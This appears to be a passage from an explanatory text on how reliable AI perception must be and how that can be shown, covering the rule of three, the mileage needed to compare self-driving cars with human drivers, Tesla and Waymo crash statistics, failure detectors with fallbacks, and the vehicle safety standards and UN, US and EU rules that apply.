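The last row is the easiest to overlook, because nothing seems to be wrong with the patient. The bedside monitors in San Francisco have a version of this case. When the ECG is noisy, they display the silent message "Artifact". If the noise continues, they raise an alarm called "Arrhythmia Suspend" and stop looking for abnormal heart rhythms, including fatal ones. If a nurse dismisses that alarm as a technical nuisance, the monitor won't detect an arrhythmia while the suspension lasts.

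Software that checks a network adds false alarms of its own. A failure detector that wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, like the one in the earlier example of 10,000 images, would produce about 8,600 false flags a day if it checked a network once a second. Drew and colleagues counted 791,632 technical alarms from patient monitors, 31% of the total. Hospitals can reduce the noise by showing brief technical faults only as text, as these monitors do with "Artifact", and sounding an alarm when a fault lasts long enough to leave the patient unmonitored.

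## How reliable perception must be and how that can be shown

An error rate means little without a unit, such as errors per image, per hour or per mile. For example, one false flag in every 1,000 checks caused 86 false alarms a day for a patient who was checked about once a second.

### Errors per image, per hour and per mile

A car's camera network that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If it makes one error per million images, it averages one error about every 28 hours, which is roughly every 830 miles at 30 mph or every 1,700 miles at 60 mph.

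Safety figures for human drivers are usually given per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. In a car travelling at 30 mph, a network that processes ten images a second would process about 110 billion images over 92 million miles.

A vision network doesn't have to be right on every frame, because most errors do no harm. In the earlier example of a stopped car, missing the car in one frame had no effect, but missing it in 14 frames in a row led to a crash. Two networks could each miss the stopped car in 1% of frames, but one might miss it in isolated frames and the other in runs of 14, and only the second network's misses would cause a crash.

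A more useful unit is the hazardous encounter, in which the car will hit something unless its perception network detects it. Suppose a car has one such encounter every 1,000 miles, and one in 100 of the resulting crashes kills someone. A car that fails in one of every 920 encounters causes one death per 92 million miles, the same rate as human drivers. To be ten times safer, it could fail in only one of every 9,200. Both figures assume that no deaths result from other causes, such as bad planning or worn brakes.

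### The rule of three

No test can prove that a network never fails, but a test without failures puts a limit on how often it fails. If p is the chance of a failure in one trial, the chance of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

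p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a network that makes no errors on 300 images has an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, takes 3 million images without an error. The rule assumes that the images are independent and resemble those in real use, so 3 million successive frames from one sunny drive are far weaker evidence.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to miles. They write R for the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C for the confidence required:

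n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a car safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and have a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. If anyone dies during the test, the car has to drive further to support the same claim.

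| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

### How many miles a comparison with human drivers needs

The rule of three gives the size of the smallest possible test. Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that this rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. The second calculation allows a 20% risk that the test misses a real improvement.

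| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100-car fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can provide evidence about them far sooner. Medical trials have the same advantage when a disease is common, as in the trial of IDx-DR.

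The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The car changes too, and if a company updates the software every few weeks, miles driven on older versions are only indirect evidence about the current one.

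Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't show that a car is safe by test-driving it before release, and need other methods as well. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without precautions, so he and his colleagues ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

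An invented example shows how much depends on that earlier confidence. Suppose engineers think a car is 90% likely to be ten times safer than human drivers and 10% likely to be ten times more dangerous. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance that the car is the safer kind rises to 99.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would rise to 96%. But if the dangerous kind were only twice as dangerous as human drivers, the same 30 million miles would raise their confidence from 90% to only 94%. A modest amount of driving can therefore rule out a very dangerous car, but isn't enough to tell a safe car from one slightly worse than human drivers.

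### Tesla's comparison of June 2016

Tesla said the Williston crash caused the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the US. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reprinted the statement. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that Autopilot was about 40% safer.

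One death is too few to support that conclusion. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.57 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. That range includes rates from four times the US average to less than a fiftieth of it.

The chance of getting such a record by luck is also high. At the average US death rate, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles would be 1.38, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 60%. Even if driving with Autopilot were twice as deadly as average, the chance would be 24%. On the day of the statement, CleanTechnica quoted a commentator who called the figures "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement".

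The comparison would be unfair even with more miles, because the two figures describe different driving. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, and freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The US figure covers every kind of road, and it includes old cars as well as motorcycles, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. A new Tesla also protects its occupants better in a crash than the average car does. Because a person was supposed to be watching, the record shows how safe the driver and Autopilot were together. It is weak evidence about the camera network alone, because no death is recorded when the network misses a truck and the driver brakes in time.

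After a fatal Model X crash in 2018, Tesla used a different benchmark of one death per 86 million miles for all US vehicles, in a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018). More recently, Tesla has listed three federal sources for its crash comparisons, one with a sample of police-reported crashes, one with crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and one with deaths. A carmaker can get very different ratios depending on which source it chooses and whether it counts its own crashes in the same way.

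### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis allow a better test, because nobody in the car can correct its mistakes. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's own data page, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's smallest test for deaths. The page compares the cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

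| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. A true average of nine serious crashes could still produce a count of three, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58.

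The reduction varies with the type of crash. Collisions between vehicles at junctions, the type that Autopilot failed to prevent at Williston, caused injuries 15 times, compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions caused injuries 88 times, compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases where another driver ran into the back of a taxi, which better perception may not prevent.

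Earlier studies found reductions of similar size. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types and again found the largest reduction at junctions.

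Insurance claims provide a separate check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

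*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. If the rates of junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell more than the overall rate, these crashes should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes, and the paper's results suggest that they do. This supports Waymo's figures only in part, because the mix of crash types can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

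How much safer Waymo's taxis appear depends on which human drivers they are compared with. Average drivers in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates would have 6.71 crashes with injuries per million miles, but those in Phoenix only 1.95. Waymo's rates were 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. If researchers compared the San Francisco taxis with drivers in Phoenix, the reduction in these crashes would shrink from 90% to 66%. Waymo rightly uses local benchmarks and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.

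Waymo also adjusts the crash figures for human drivers upwards because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. That estimate comes from national data and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

Another possible mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 makes its taxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are. Waymo compares its rate with the rate of crashed vehicles.

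The data have important gaps:

- Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a reliable comparison. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles, so even a record of none would fall just short of the 275 million needed.
- The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' use of urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
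- The figures combine many versions of the software. A recent update could make the cars worse for some time before the average showed it.
- The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, so a car can beat the average driver by a wide margin without being much better than a sober and attentive one.

Waymo's employees did much of this research, although journals have peer-reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. The evidence is strong that these taxis injure fewer people than average drivers on the same streets. It is a much weaker guide to how often their perception fails, because a second sensor or cautious planning may prevent a crash after a camera network misses something. It also does not apply to a car with different sensors, such as a Tesla with only cameras.

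### What a failure detector adds

A company that can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles can estimate the risk from its parts. Let p be the chance that the network fails in a hazardous encounter, d the share of those failures that the detector catches, and f the share of warnings after which the fallback prevents a crash. The chance that an encounter ends in a crash is then

p × (1 − d × f)

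If the network fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters and the detector catches 95% of those failures, 1 in 200,000 encounters ends in a crash, assuming the fallback always works. With one encounter every 1,000 miles, that is a crash every 200 million miles, compared with every 10 million without the detector. The benefit shrinks quickly if the fallback is unreliable.

| Warnings after which the fallback works | Encounters that end in a crash |
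|---|---|
| All | 1 in 200,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 168,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 19,000 |

The mean takeover time in 129 studies was 2.7 seconds, so a human driver who gets less than three seconds' warning could easily belong in the last row. Giving the warning two seconds earlier could then make a large difference, whereas improving the detector from 95% to 100% would make almost none.

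The formula leaves out the risk from false alarms. If the detector makes the car stop needlessly once every 1,000 miles, and one in 100,000 of those stops causes a crash, there will be one such crash every 100 million miles. That is twice the rate of the remaining crashes from missed objects in the first row.

It is also hard to show that a detector really catches 95% of failures. By the rule of three, the car would need 600,000 hazardous encounters without a crash to show a rate below 1 in 200,000. Testing the detector separately seems easier, because 59 network failures in a row, all caught, are enough to show that it catches at least 95%:

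0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

However, a network that fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters produces 59 failures in about 590,000 encounters. Separate testing saves almost no driving unless engineers can produce the failures some other way.

Simulation or recordings can show how reliable perception is, but only if they include the kinds of error that happen on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that estimates crash rates. In about 6,000 test runs, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planning software the true position of every object, so the test found planning errors but could not reveal perception errors.

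Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about events too rare for a fleet to encounter quickly, though it depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces what the sensors would have measured.

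Near misses are another faster source of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an October 2026 presentation by the European Commission on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. But such data include a close approach only if a sensor measured it, so a car that never detected the other vehicle might record no near miss.

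### Inputs that defeat the network and its detector

The formula also assumes that the 95% applies to failures in use. A detector may reach 95% on a test set of mostly clear images and do much worse in fog, where the network makes most of its errors. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Conditions | Network failures per million encounters | Caught by the detector | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
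| Clear | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Fog | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| All | 100 | 54.5% | 45.5 |

The network still fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters, but the detector now misses a failure in about 1 in 22,000 encounters instead of 1 in 200,000. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from fog.

Such overlap in failures is likely for several reasons. A detector that uses the same image as the network lacks the same information when fog hides an object. One that uses the network's internal features can't recover details the network has discarded. If both were trained on the same pictures, and none showed an overturned truck, both may fail when one appears. Zhu and colleagues found such overlap with damaged images, and NHTSA is investigating similar cases in Tesla's FSD.

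Engineers can reduce the overlap by basing the detector on something other than the camera, such as radar or a weather report. They also need to test the detector on the network's real failures, sorted by condition, rather than on a convenient mixture of easy and hard images.

### What the vehicle safety standards require

No single test can show that a failure rate is very low, so vehicle safety standards mostly require companies to follow a process and justify their conclusions. Four standards matter most for perception.

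| Standard | What it covers | Example for a camera network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A damaged memory chip changes the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system that works as designed | The network has no training images of trailers from the side |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training data contain too few images taken in fog |
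| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | The company claims that the car can handle crossing trucks and has to justify this |

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, ranks hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. For the strictest level, D, its target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or 3 billion miles at 30 mph. This target doesn't measure how often a network misses a pedestrian when its hardware is working.

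ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers hazards that arise when sensors and algorithms aren't good enough for a situation, or when people misuse a system in ways the company could have foreseen. The Williston crash involved both. The standard has developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Developers then test to find unknown hazards, and either improve the system or restrict where it can operate.

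ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI to both of these. It covers how developers choose and check training data, test a model, and monitor its performance after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the US standards body UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a product is safe enough. The standard sets no limit on the number of missed objects, but it requires companies to choose measures that would show after release that an assumption was wrong. For example, a company could count how often the radar finds a vehicle that the camera network missed. If this happens more often than the company assumed in its safety case, it has to revise the case.

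This approach suits perception better than a single pass mark because it forces a company to explain why its tests resemble real driving. But a company can write a convincing argument around poor evidence. An assessor needs enough independence and access to the data to notice, for example, that a detector's 95% score came from tests in clear weather.

### UN and US rules on automated driving

The United Nations has now built its rules for automated driving around the same idea. A UN working party adopted a draft in January 2026. Its central principle, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The rules cover systems that do all of the driving while they are on, but not driver assistance, according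 to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They therefore don't apply to Tesla's FSD as long as it is a Level 2 system.

The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety over the product's whole life, credible tests (including simulations), and continuous monitoring once the cars are on the road. The cars must also record safety data for investigators. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, points out that the rules require a safety case instead of setting one numerical limit.

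There are two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, authorities approve a vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval. The version for members of this agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for members of the 1998 agreement, including the US, and changes a country's law only if that country adopts it.

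"Competent and careful" is a stricter benchmark than Waymo's average driver, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. A British proposal from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase. One could model a reference driver with a certain reaction time and another could describe how a careful driver behaves, so two cars could meet the same requirement by different measures.

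Officials are already working on other gaps. Documents from an October 2026 meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, include a British list of requirements that have no matching assessment. Japan wants to examine end-to-end driving models because it's hard to find out why they make mistakes. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group propose that if a person fails to respond, the car must keep control and bring itself to a safer state instead of handing over. This would make the fallback in the formula less dependent on a driver's attention.

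In the US, companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but set no minimum performance for an automated driving system's perception. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and much of the evidence about Waymo comes from those reports.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year. The proposed topics include safety cases, testing methods, driverless operation and monitoring after release. Companies could ignore the updated guidance, so it would not by itself provide the check on operating limits that the NTSB asked for after the Williston crash.

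### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device. A network used as a safety component in supplying electricity may also be high-risk, which could include some networks that monitor power plants. Cars have their own approval law, so the requirements don't apply to them directly, but the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles.

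Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life but doesn't give a number. The maker has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to make a product robust, and these could include a failure detector with a fallback.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, overrule it and stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A maker can't meet this requirement just by displaying a confidence score, because a high score on a wrong result could increase that reliance.

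*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment delaying these duties took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk uses that the Act lists by name, such as safety components in electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

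Makers will then also have to state, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups of people. This requirement could have exposed the pneumothorax network's weakness on patients without a chest drain, but only if its developers had thought to test those patients separately.
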